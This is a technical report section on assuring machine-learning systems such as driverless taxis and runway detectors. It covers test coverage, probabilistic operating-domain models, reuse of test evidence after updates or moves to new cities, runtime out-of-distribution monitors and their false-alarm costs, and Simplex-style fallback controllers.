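*Coverage* is how much of the space inside the operating limits the tests have sampled. ISO requires developers to analyse coverage by comparing their test scenarios with the operational design domain. Coverage falls quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with five levels each make 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. The 30,000 tests needed to support a failure rate below one in 10,000 could include at most 0.3% of them, and an eleventh condition would reduce that to 0.06%. Ruling out impossible combinations helps, but nearly a million would remain even if nine in ten were impossible.

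Instead of testing every combination of conditions, software testers often use *pairwise testing*, which covers every pair of levels from different conditions at least once. Ten conditions with five levels each form 45 pairs of conditions, each with 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,125. Each test covers 45 of these, and a well-designed set of a few dozen tests covers them all. Such a set will find a fault that appears whenever two conditions coincide, such as rain and darkness, but it can miss a fault that requires three. There are 15,000 three-way combinations, and 40 tests can cover at most 4,800. Pairwise testing also works best for faults that appear every time the conditions coincide. If a model fails on one rainy night scene in 500, a single test of rain at night will almost certainly miss the problem.

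Testers can also concentrate on the edges of each range by testing at, just inside and just outside each limit. These tests show whether the system detects when it reaches its limits and whether developers have set them too wide. ISO also recommends tests outside the limits to check that people cannot misuse the system there. If a machine's performance gets steadily worse towards the extremes, testers can infer from good results at both ends that it also works in the middle. Learned models do not always behave this way. A model that inspects welds might work at angles of 0 and 30 degrees but fail at 17 because few of its training images had that angle.

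The weld protocol tests a series of angles, which is better than testing only the ends of the range, but it combines the results into one score that could hide a problem at 17 degrees. It also scores rotation, displacement, blur and brightness separately, so a good result does not show that the program can handle a weld that is both tilted and dim. Ten ranges have 1,024 combinations in which every condition is at one end of its range, and testers who vary one condition at a time may never test any of them.

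### A probability model of the conditions

Pairwise and edge tests can find faults, but they do not estimate how often a system will fail in use, because they do not follow the operational profile. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A test with 900 cats and 100 dogs puts its accuracy at 94%, but in Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, its accuracy would be 90.7%. Combinatorial methods such as pairwise testing would likewise choose about as many yellowish dogs as black ones, whatever their real numbers.

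Wiesbrock's method, from September 2026, adds probabilities to an expert's list of conditions. The main example is obstacle detection for driverless trains. The modeller divides the possible situations into classes by properties such as the curvature of the track, the type and distance of signals, and the weather. Because there are far too many classes to write down and maintain a probability for each, the modeller states how common each value is overall and describes the dependencies with simple functions, for example to make it warmer in summer than in winter. An algorithm then calculates how likely the values are to occur together. To create a test, a program draws a class at random according to its probability, then draws exact values within the class, such as the radius of a curve.

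The method also tells testers when they can stop. Suppose the system must fail in less than a proportion p₀ of cases, and its developers expect the true rate p to be half that. The number of tests needed is

n ≥ [(z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀))) / (p₀ − p)]²

Here z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and depend on the acceptable risks of rejecting a good system and of passing a bad one. If p₀ is 1%, p is 0.5% and both risks are 5%, then z₁ and z₂ are both 1.645 and n is about 3,130. About 300 tests without a failure would support the same claim, but a system that fails once in 200 uses has only a 22% chance of passing all 300, compared with about a 95% chance of passing the larger test.

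Testers can also reuse old results by assigning each old test to its class and weighting the result by how common that class is in use. This works only if every class that matters has at least one test, and it changes the statistical confidence that the results support.

All these results depend on the probabilities in the model. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough models did significantly better than combinatorial selection. But a representative set of tests contains few rare situations, so developers may still need pairwise and edge tests to look for faults in those situations.

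The classes also have to be fine enough. Ideally, the modeller keeps dividing them until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class, though Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically. In one example, a train is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. The system misses only one in 10 billion people with light skin, but two in 100 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system appears to meet the requirement. Testing each group separately reveals that it misses too many people with dark skin, but only if the model includes skin colour.

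### Features that nobody named

People describe operating limits in words such as "rain" and "daylight", but an image model works from pixel values, and its errors may depend on patterns that nobody has a word for. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper by Ryan and McDermid from the 2024 SAFECOMP safety conference, contrasts such models with physical components. Engineers design a component for a certain temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves that range. The machine's operators also understand its surroundings much as its designers do, so they can notice a problem and act. Some software limits are as easy to check as a temperature range, such as a list of tools that an AI agent may use.

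Ryan and McDermid argue that engineers cannot be sure how a learned model will perform even in the conditions they designed it for, and that the model has no understanding of those conditions. Their example is an object detector that identified street art on a building as a bus. Limits on weather, light and road type would not exclude that scene. They think tighter limits and more unusual test cases will at best close a few of the gaps, and may give developers false confidence.

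Human perception easily becomes the standard for setting limits. In the weld tests, the testers increased the blur until they could no longer see the weld, and they set the brightness bounds the same way. Confiance AI also chose out-of-limits images that were unambiguous to humans. But a program may fail on an image that looks clear to a person. Deriving the limits from data does not solve this problem, because engineers still choose which quantities to record. For example, limits based on altitude and speed cannot exclude an unusual reflection on a camera lens.

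Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers probe the trained model to find where it works, then compare the result with the human description of the limits. Under their proposal, engineers who find a gap first look for a safeguard elsewhere in the system. They retrain the model only if the gap is dangerous and no safeguard would deal with it more effectively, since retraining can change where the model works. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is, because engineers would have to translate the model's internal workings into terms they can use in a safety analysis.

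Operating limits can be useful even if they don't list the causes of error. If testers draw their tests at random from real operation within the limits, unidentified causes of error appear in the tests about as often as they do in use, and the measured failure rate includes the errors they cause. Thirty thousand taxi trips without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 trips, even if nobody knows that street art confuses the detector. For this purpose, the limits only have to define where the testers sample.

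This works only if the tests come from real operation. A simulator that builds scenes from a list of named conditions contains other features only if its makers added them. Wiesbrock recommends simulation as a way to produce enough tests, which has the same weakness. The unnamed features must also stay about as common as they were during testing, so the third premise, that use matches the tests, becomes more important. If a city commissions fifty new murals, the taxis may fail more often while staying within every stated limit, and an instrument that checks those limits will not detect the change.

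## How far test results carry to new places and new versions

The third premise in the argument for reliance is that the system in use and the mix of situations it handles match those in the tests. This can stop being true when a company uses the system somewhere new or changes it. The old results are then still valid, but only for the place and version that were tested.

### A situation the tests missed

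Suppose a driverless taxi fails every time it meets a horse-drawn carriage and never fails otherwise. In its first city it meets a carriage on 1 in 100,000 trips. Testers run 30,000 trips there to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000. The chance that none of those trips includes a carriage is (1 − 1/100,000)^30,000, or about 74%, so the taxi will probably pass. The claim is also true in that city, where the real failure rate is a tenth of the claimed limit.

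The company then expands to a city full of tourists, where a taxi meets a carriage on 1 in 1,000 trips. The failure rate there is also 1 in 1,000, ten times the rate the tests were meant to rule out. The software is the same, and the new city's roads, weather and hours all fall within the stated limits. The company cannot exclude carriages from those limits because nobody knows they are a problem.

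A fairly small local test would probably find the problem with carriages, since 3,000 trips in the new city have a 95% chance of including at least one. If carriages appeared on only 1 in 5,000 trips, the test would need 15,000 trips for the same chance, even though the failure rate would still be twice what the company claimed. A short local trial can therefore easily miss a modest rise in the failure rate, even if it would catch a large one.

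As with the scan reader at two hospitals, the overall failure rate is a weighted average, and moving the system changes the weights. If no situation is more than k times as common in the new place as in the old one, the overall rate can rise by at most a factor of k, which is 100 in the example. A developer could multiply the tested failure rate by k to get an upper limit for the new place, but would have to know how much more common each situation that matters is there. Weather records and traffic counts provide this only for situations that somebody thought to count.

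Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, builds a statistical model on this average, with uncertainty about both the weights and the failure rates. He shows with constructed examples that an assessor who uses a single average rate can be too optimistic, even with conservative Bayesian inference. In his model, a run of accident-free driving can raise the predicted accident rate. This can happen, for example, when the car turns out to meet dangerous conditions more often than expected. Suppose an assessor expects 1 crash per million miles on motorways, 10 per million in cities, and one mile in ten to be in a city, which gives an overall rate of 1.9 per million. The first 10,000 miles then pass without a crash, but half of them are in cities. That is too few miles to change the two crash rates much, but the mix of roads suggests that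 the overall rate is nearer 5.5 per million.

### Borrowing from other cities

Popov assumes that the rates in different conditions are independent, so a good record in one is no evidence about another. Insurers usually assume the opposite. When a city's own record is too short to set a price, they blend it with the average of other cities, using a method called *credibility weighting*:

blended rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate, where Z = w / (w + K)

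Here w is the city's exposure, such as miles driven. K is the typical variance of results within a city divided by the variance of the true rates between cities, so it is larger when results within each city fluctuate more and smaller when cities differ more. A larger K gives more weight to the average and less to the city's own record.

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied this to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. Companies must report such crashes to the US road safety regulator, whoever was at fault. The reports do not include mileage, so Jang estimated it at about 116 million miles from Waymo's published totals.

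| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own record (Z) | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, the distance at which a city's own record gets half the weight. No city reached that distance in this period.

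The table also shows that a record from one city can be a poor guide to another. At the Phoenix rate, San Francisco would have had about 105 crashes, but it had 254. The same company operated in all four cities and, according to the crash reports, nearly always used the same software version.

Blending suits an insurer better than a safety regulator. An insurer covering many cities can afford to charge too little in one if it charges too much in another. A regulator deciding about Austin needs to know how high the crash rate there might be, and blending lowers the estimate from 10.15 crashes per million miles to 6.12. At the lower rate, Austin would have had about 45 crashes instead of 74, and chance can't explain a gap that large if crashes occur independently at a steady rate. Jang's weights are low because he estimated K from the variation in rates between quarters and software versions,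 which was greater than chance alone would produce.

Austin's high rate may be partly an error. Jang divided the recent miles among the cities according to each city's share of all the miles Waymo had ever driven. If service in a city has grown faster than elsewhere, this method undercounts its recent miles and overstates its crash rate.

Jang's main innovation is to give similar cities more influence, whereas ordinary credibility weighting gives every other city the same influence. He divided seven cities into 5,239 hexagons, each about 460 metres across, and described each one by its roads, junctions, population, land use and past fatal crashes. He then trained a small neural network to give similar representations to hexagons where human drivers crash at similar rates. Averaging over each city gives a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each pair of cities. Boston scores 0.87 with San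 Francisco, for example, so a forecast for Boston would draw mainly on San Francisco's record.

To test this, Jang fitted models to three of the cities and predicted crashes in the fourth. A model that treated all cities as identical did very badly, with a total score of −133 (higher is better). One that let cities differ but ignored similarity scored −28, and one that used the learned similarity scored −30. The differences between the models that let cities differ were within the noise. One warning sign is that Austin and Phoenix have the highest similarity of any pair among the four cities, 0.91, but also the highest and lowest crash rates.

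Jang argues that four cities are too few to judge the learned measure, and estimates from simulations that about twelve would be needed. With twelve, the learned measure would beat a simpler measure of similarity in 80% of comparisons. But the simulated cities differed from each other in exactly the way the learned measure predicts. About twelve cities would therefore be needed to show the measure's advantage if it is right, but the simulation is not evidence that it is right.

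The forecasts for new cities are also very uncertain. For Boston, the central estimate is 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.3. For Miami, the interval runs from 0.045 to 11.3. The central estimates for Boston, Miami and Denver are all less than half the lowest rate in the table, probably because Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. For the version in about 99% of the crash reports, that effect multiplies the rate by about six. Including it would raise Boston's estimate to about 7, close to San Francisco's rate.

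The method assumes that crashes occur independently once the rate is known, and that any differences between cities that the model does not describe follow a bell curve. The learned measure also assumes that places where human drivers crash at similar rates are similarly hard for software. Jang acknowledges that this last assumption may not hold for problems specific to automated driving, such as roadworks or emergency vehicles. The carriage in the earlier example is one such problem, since it may cause human drivers no trouble.

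### Why a new version weakens the old record

A software update can raise or lower the failure rate, because a change that removes one fault can introduce another. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant updates, and they count further training or a new decision threshold as significant.

Restarting the mileage count after every update would require a lot of driving. At the pace in Jang's data, Waymo's fleet would need more than two years on a single version to cover the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. It is also hard for outsiders to tell when to restart the count, because Jang found only three version labels in the public crash reports, far too few to separate one update from the next.

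If an updated version of a learned model scores as well as the old one on the same tests, that is only weak evidence that the update made no difference. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data like the training data. These models may behave differently on other data, and nothing in the process determines which one the developer gets. In one experiment, 50 image classifiers differed only in the *seed*, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Their scores were nearly equal on ordinary test images but diverged on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones. Models that screened photographs of the retina likewise differed when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from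 the training data.

Versions of newer models can also perform almost identically on one kind of data and very differently on another. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition system built on a language model, using 460 hours of recorded audiobooks. They did this six times from the same starting model, changing only the random seed. On other audiobook recordings, the six versions' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from the general public, they differed by up to 8.57 points. A developer who chose the version with the lowest error rate on audiobooks would have chosen the one with the highest error rate on Common Voice.

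More testing does not remove this variation. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their set of accented speech from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the statistical uncertainty in each version's results shrank ninefold, but the differences between versions hardly changed, because the versions really are different. The error bars in a typical report cover only this statistical uncertainty, not the differences between versions. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the six versions spanned 4.68 points, while the usual 95% interval for a single version was 1.76 points wide.

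Larger models and more varied data appear to reduce the variation between seeds. Three seeds of a model about four times the size had a spread of 2.66 points on Common Voice. Training on 960 hours that included more difficult recordings reduced but did not remove the seed's effect on the gaps between groups of speakers. Training for longer on the same 460 hours did not help. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that language models assign to the next word. Late in training, larger models with different seeds became more alike again, but small ones never did. Agreement was weaker on rare words than on common ones. If the same holds for other kinds of input, retrained versions will differ most in the rare situations that a test set is least likely to contain.

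None of this invalidates a test of one model in one setting. The six speech systems did have nearly equal error rates on audiobooks. But if a retrained model scores as well as before in one setting, its developer cannot assume that it still works in another, and has to test it there too. A modest sample is enough to detect a difference of several percentage points in common errors, but testing for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses again takes about 30,000 tests.

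### What an assessor can keep after a change

Discarding the entire old record seems wasteful if the change was small. Conservative Bayesian inference can keep part of it. The assessor states a probability, φ, that the new version or place is no worse than the old one, and the method calculates the lowest confidence in the new one that is consistent with φ and the other stated beliefs.

Zhao and colleagues worked this out for the assessor who starts 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. As before, 69 million miles without a death support a 95% confident claim that the car is at least as safe as a human. The company then releases a new version or moves to a new city. If the assessor is certain that the change did no harm, the old miles count in full and the company needs no new ones. The company needs about 19 million new miles without a death if the assessor is 99%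 certain, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% certain.

The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed, even though the assessor has more evidence and thinks the new version is probably no worse. This is because the assessor's 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied directly to the old version, while the assessor has said only that the new version is probably no worse than the old. The remaining 20% chance that it is worse includes the possibility that it just misses the safety claim, and only new miles can rule that out.

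A longer clean record for the old version can eventually lower confidence in the new one. A very long clean record is strong evidence that the old version was nearly perfect, in which case the new version can easily be worse. The assessor's stated beliefs allow all of the 20% doubt to fall on the case where the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is worse. As the old record grows, this case becomes more probable relative to the others, so confidence in the new version falls.

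Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this result with a stronger assumption, which they call *unconditional improvement*. The assessor must believe, with probability φ, that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. This is reasonable if, for example, engineers add an independent monitor that can only stop the vehicle, because the new version should then fail only where the old one also failed. φ is still below 1 because the analysis could be wrong, for instance by overlooking crashes that the monitor causes by braking unnecessarily.

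Under this assumption, more clean operation of the old version always raises the guaranteed confidence in the claim about the new version, up to a limit. As the old version's record grows indefinitely, this confidence approaches the value given by the earlier formula for a single system, with φ in place of the initial 90%. With no tests of the new version, that value is φ, so even an endless clean record of the old version cannot make an assessor more confident in the new version than in the claim that the change did no harm.

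The saving can still be large. In the earlier example, the assessor who was only 10% confident that the system met its goal needed about 52,000 clean tests without an old record. With a very long clean record for the old version, the same assessor needs about 7,500 if φ is 90% and none if φ is 99%.

Unlike adding a monitor, retraining a model gives no reason to think that the new failures are a subset of the old ones, and underspecification is a reason to doubt it. An assessor could still estimate φ from how often past retraining made the system worse, but that is the weaker kind of belief, for which a long record from the old version can be counterproductive.

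The newest work in this line looks at what happens when conditions change but the software doesn't. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. In their example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which they take as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and wants to claim that it fails in at most one in 1,000.

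After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the guaranteed confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds very little. The abstract *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) reports a similar pattern for a related method, in which the old record contributes most while there is still little experience after the change.

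Even an exchange rate of about eight old scenarios to one new one depends on the new conditions being easier. A company that had tested in summer and wanted to drive in winter would have little basis for 90% confidence that winter is no worse. The 14% and 9% also include only scenarios already classed as difficult. If the car has an unknown weakness that appears mainly in summer, such as failing to recognise horse-drawn carriages, the comparison will make summer look safer than it is.

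## Detecting that a system has left its limits, and what happens next

The fourth premise in the argument for reliance is that the system either stays inside its limits or reaches a safe state after leaving them. Few systems can always stay inside their limits, because of conditions such as snow, dirty lenses and unexpected roadworks. Most therefore need a monitor that detects exits without raising too many false alarms, and a fallback that works when the monitor raises an alarm.

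### Three kinds of monitor

Safety engineers and machine learning researchers have mostly developed monitors separately and sometimes use the same words for different things. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three kinds.

A *limits monitor* checks the conditions named in the operating limits, such as position, speed or rainfall. It usually applies simple rules to readings from separate sensors, so engineers can verify it by established methods. Flight tests in *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023) indicate that such monitoring can support both performance and safety. But the monitor misses anything the limits don't name. A driverless taxi that enters a lane closed for roadworks may still satisfy every condition its monitor checks.

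A *similarity monitor* checks whether an input resembles the model's training data. It is meant to flag inputs that don't, called *out-of-distribution inputs*, even when every named condition holds.

An *error monitor* checks for signs that the model's answer is wrong. These include low confidence, unusual values inside the model, and contradictions over time, such as a runway that disappears for one video frame and then returns. The monitor can run only after the model has processed at least part of the input.

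A monitor that compared each answer with the truth would be better than any of these, but Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, that the correct answers are often unavailable during use. Engineers therefore track changes in the inputs or predictions instead.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is an imperfect substitute for detecting errors, because a model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and get a familiar one wrong. Most published "out-of-distribution detectors" use values from inside the model, so Dario and colleagues count them as error monitors. When one of these detectors raises an alarm, engineers cannot tell whether the input was unfamiliar or the model misread a familiar one.

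### A test on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a model that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They counted an answer as correct only if the box the model drew closely matched the runway's true position.

The limits monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, and its path had to be within 4 degrees of the centreline. The operating limits also required clear daylight without rain or fog, but the monitor could not check this because the images had no weather data.

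The similarity monitor was based on one by Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. It works in four steps.

1. For every training image, calculate the brightness, the colour saturation, the entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
2. For each of these four properties, fit a smooth curve that describes how often each value occurs.
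3. Use the curve to set cut-offs that exclude the most extreme values, such as the outermost 1%.
4. In use, calculate the same four properties for each new image, and reject the image if any of them is outside its range.

With a 1% cut-off, the four checks together should reject at most about 4% of images like those used in training. In the test, the monitor rejected 19.1% of images. The training images showed only 22 runways and the test images showed 79 others, so ordinary differences between airports may have caused many of the rejections. The monitor also doesn't check what an image shows, so a picture of a motorway would pass if its brightness, saturation, entropy and edges were similar to those of a runway.

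The error monitor recorded the values in the model's last internal layer whenever the model correctly detected a runway in training. It grouped these values and drew a box around each group. In use, it rejected any detection whose values fell outside all the boxes.

The test used 2,212 computer-generated images, and the model was wrong on 20.2% of them. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from the others, is the error rate among the images each monitor accepted.

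| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Limits | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Similarity | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

The monitors caught different errors, so together they caught nearly half of all the wrong answers, but they rejected 40.8% of the images to do it. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught wrong answers on 8.2% of all images, compared with the monitors' 9.7%, so wrong answers were only slightly less common among the images that remained. The error monitor caught the most errors per image rejected, almost twice as many as random rejection would have.

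These figures slightly understate how well the limits monitor works. They count rejecting an image from outside the landing zone as a mistake if the model happened to find the runway, even though the operating limits require the monitor to reject that image.

The researchers then degraded the images with blur, fog, noise or excess brightness but left the recorded position unchanged, so the limits monitor had nothing to detect. Under the heaviest out-of-focus blur, the model was wrong on 61.6% of images, and the similarity monitor caught all of these errors by rejecting every image. It did much worse under medium frosted-glass blur, when the model was wrong on 38.6% of images and the monitor missed most of these errors (32.7% of all images). The error monitor did worst under the heaviest noise, when the model was wrong on 81.6% of images and the monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of images.

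Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many correct answers to be used in safety-critical systems. They deliberately used simple monitors to illustrate the three kinds, so more sophisticated ones could do better.

### Why no detector works for everything

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can improve only up to a theoretical limit. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that no method trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible performance for every possible kind of unfamiliar input, however much data it trains on.

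One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a blurred grey shape appears in 1% of familiar photographs and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If one photograph in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the shape appears in about 20 familiar photographs for every unfamiliar one, so the detector should usually accept photographs that contain it. If half of all photographs are unfamiliar, the detector should reject them. The training data contain only familiar photographs, so they are the same in both cases and cannot be used to determine which policy is right.

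Fang and colleagues also proved that, under some technical conditions on the detector, detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that it remains impossible in general even if the detector doesn't have to meet those conditions. Any finite set of training examples fits infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and the examples don't show which one is correct.

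Detection becomes possible if we can assume the missing information, for example that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the number of examples grows. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that this works, but we can't know in advance how many examples the detector will need without a bound on how widely the familiar inputs are spread. The hard part in practice is finding a measure of distance that separates the two groups. For images, Fang and colleagues expect detection to succeed when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style.

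These results rule out a universal detector of unfamiliar inputs, though a good detector for a particular kind may still be possible. A developer who claims that a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs therefore has to say which kinds and why.

Many existing detectors also measure something other than unfamiliarity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, because it learned only the features that separate the two. A detector based on the model's confidence would then accept the aeroplane, and it might reject an ordinary photograph in which the animal is hard to identify.

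Detectors that use the model's internal features can also fail, because those features may not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested how well a standard detector separated dogs from those classes. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, was 0.537. A perfect detector would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. The detector did poorly because training had not required the model to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

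### How well recent detectors work

One of the most effective detectors for image classifiers uses the *Mahalanobis distance*. The developer runs the training images through the classifier and records the list of numbers, called features, that it computes just before its answer. The next step is to average the features for each class and measure how much they usually vary. For a new image with features f, the squared distance from a class with average m is

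d² = (f − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − m)

S describes how the features vary around their class averages. Dividing by S makes a given difference count for more in directions where familiar images vary less. If they typically vary by 1 unit in one direction and 3 units in another, a difference of 3 units gives a d² of 9 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The detector rejects the image if even the nearest class is too far away.

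*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that a more accurate classifier can make this detector worse. The detector wrongly accepted 31.3% of unfamiliar images with a classifier that was 84.5% accurate, and 58.2% with one that was 87.1% accurate. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a bell curve of the same shape, and the better classifier's features did not. Scaling every feature vector to the same length improved the detector across 44 classifiers.

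Even the improved version's performance depends heavily on what it has to detect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on one strong classifier, with each detector set to accept 95% of familiar images. The best detector on pictures of unfamiliar plants wrongly accepted 1.2% of them, while the best on the hardest set wrongly accepted 65.0%. That set contained 655 images from ImageNet, a standard image collection, that people had mistakenly placed in one of its 1,000 classes, such as a freshwater fish labelled as an electric ray.

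They also tested models that compare images with words. These can flag an image that matches the name of something outside the known classes better than it matches any known class. The best combination still accepted 51% of the hardest images when another AI model suggested the names, but the same model accepted only 6.0% when the researchers supplied the correct names of all the unfamiliar objects. This is consistent with the theory, because the model could separate the images well once it was told what to look for.

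Detectors can miss many unfamiliar objects even in a factory, where the camera and lighting stay the same. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 22 detectors on images from an industrial machine that sorts foods such as nuts and grains. When set to keep 95% of good items, the best detector let through 36% of unfamiliar foods and 20% of non-food items. In one test with almonds, it let through more than half of the cigarette butts and about 90% of the wood pellets.

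The researchers say that rejecting 5% of good items is usually unacceptable in practice. When they set the detector to keep 99% of good items, it let through 55% of unfamiliar foods and 37% of non-food items.

Detectors do worse still on some data other than images. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark that covers predictions of material properties, found that detectors performed close to chance on average. The strongest family of detectors had a mean AUROC of 0.553, even when the researchers chose its best member for each task. When used to decide which predictions to withhold, current detectors achieved at most 37% of a perfect detector's improvement over random choice.

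### The cost of false alarms

A detector with much better figures than these can still produce mostly false alarms if exits are rare. Suppose the system leaves its limits in 1 of every 1,000 uses, and the detector catches 95% of these exits but raises a false alarm in 1% of other uses. A million uses would then give the following results.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the limits | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
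| Inside the limits | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, about 9%, are correct. To make half of them correct, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.1% while still catching 95% of exits. If the monitor performed only as well as the sorting detector does on unfamiliar foods when it keeps 99% of good items, about 4% of alarms would be correct, and the monitor would miss more than half of the exits.

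For a taxi company that runs 10,000 trips a day, the monitor in the table would raise about 109 alarms a day, about 100 of them false. If staff spend five minutes on each alarm, checking them would take about nine hours a day, including more than eight hours on false alarms. The monitor would also miss about one exit every two days. If staff get used to false alarms and dismiss half of all alarms without looking, the share of exits that anyone acts on falls from 95% to 47.5%.

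If the car instead stops automatically at every alarm, nobody has to pay attention, but about 100 trips a day end in an unnecessary stop. There are about 10.5 false alarms for each correct one, so stopping every time makes sense if an unhandled exit is more than 10.5 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. An exit that could cause a fatal crash easily meets that condition, unless the stops are dangerous too.

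The 1% in this example is for a whole trip, but monitors usually check much more often. A monitor that checks once a second makes 1,200 checks in a 20-minute trip. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an average trip will have 12 false alarms. To keep the rate at 1% per trip, each check can have only about a 1 in 120,000 chance of a false alarm, assuming the checks are independent.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row before the system reacts. This helps less if the cause persists, as when low sun shines into a camera for a minute. It also delays the reaction, and a car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 60 metres during a three-second delay. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, found that some detectors distinguish normal from abnormal conditions well but are slow to reach the alarm threshold.

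### Switching to a simpler controller

After an alarm, the fallback determines what the system does. The computer scientist Lui Sha described one of the best-known arrangements, called *Simplex*, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers call this and similar methods *run-time assurance*.

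The complex controller runs the system most of the time. The decision module repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could still bring the system to safety if it took over. When that is about to become impossible, the module switches to the simple controller. It switches back only when the system is well inside the safe region again, because otherwise the two controllers might alternate rapidly.

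For example, suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle and the simple controller can only brake. At speed v, with braking deceleration a and a delay of t before the brakes act, the car needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres a second, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, the stopping distance is 50 metres: 10 during the delay and 40 while braking. The decision module has to switch before the gap falls to 50 metres. While the gap is larger, the complex controller can do anything, so engineers do not have to prove that it behaves well. They only have to verify the braking, the distance measurement and the switch.

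This is a big advantage for systems that use machine learning, because it reduces the number of parts that need strong evidence. Operating limits also help the designers of a fallback. On ice, the car's deceleration might drop to 1 metre per second squared, and it would need 210 metres to stop. A car that always kept that distance would brake constantly in city traffic. If the operating limits exclude ice, the designers can use 50 metres, but they depend on the monitor to detect ice.

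A less abrupt alternative is a *control barrier function*, which adjusts each command just enough to keep the system in a safe set of states. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* notes that the guarantees of a control barrier function also weaken when assumptions about the surroundings fail.

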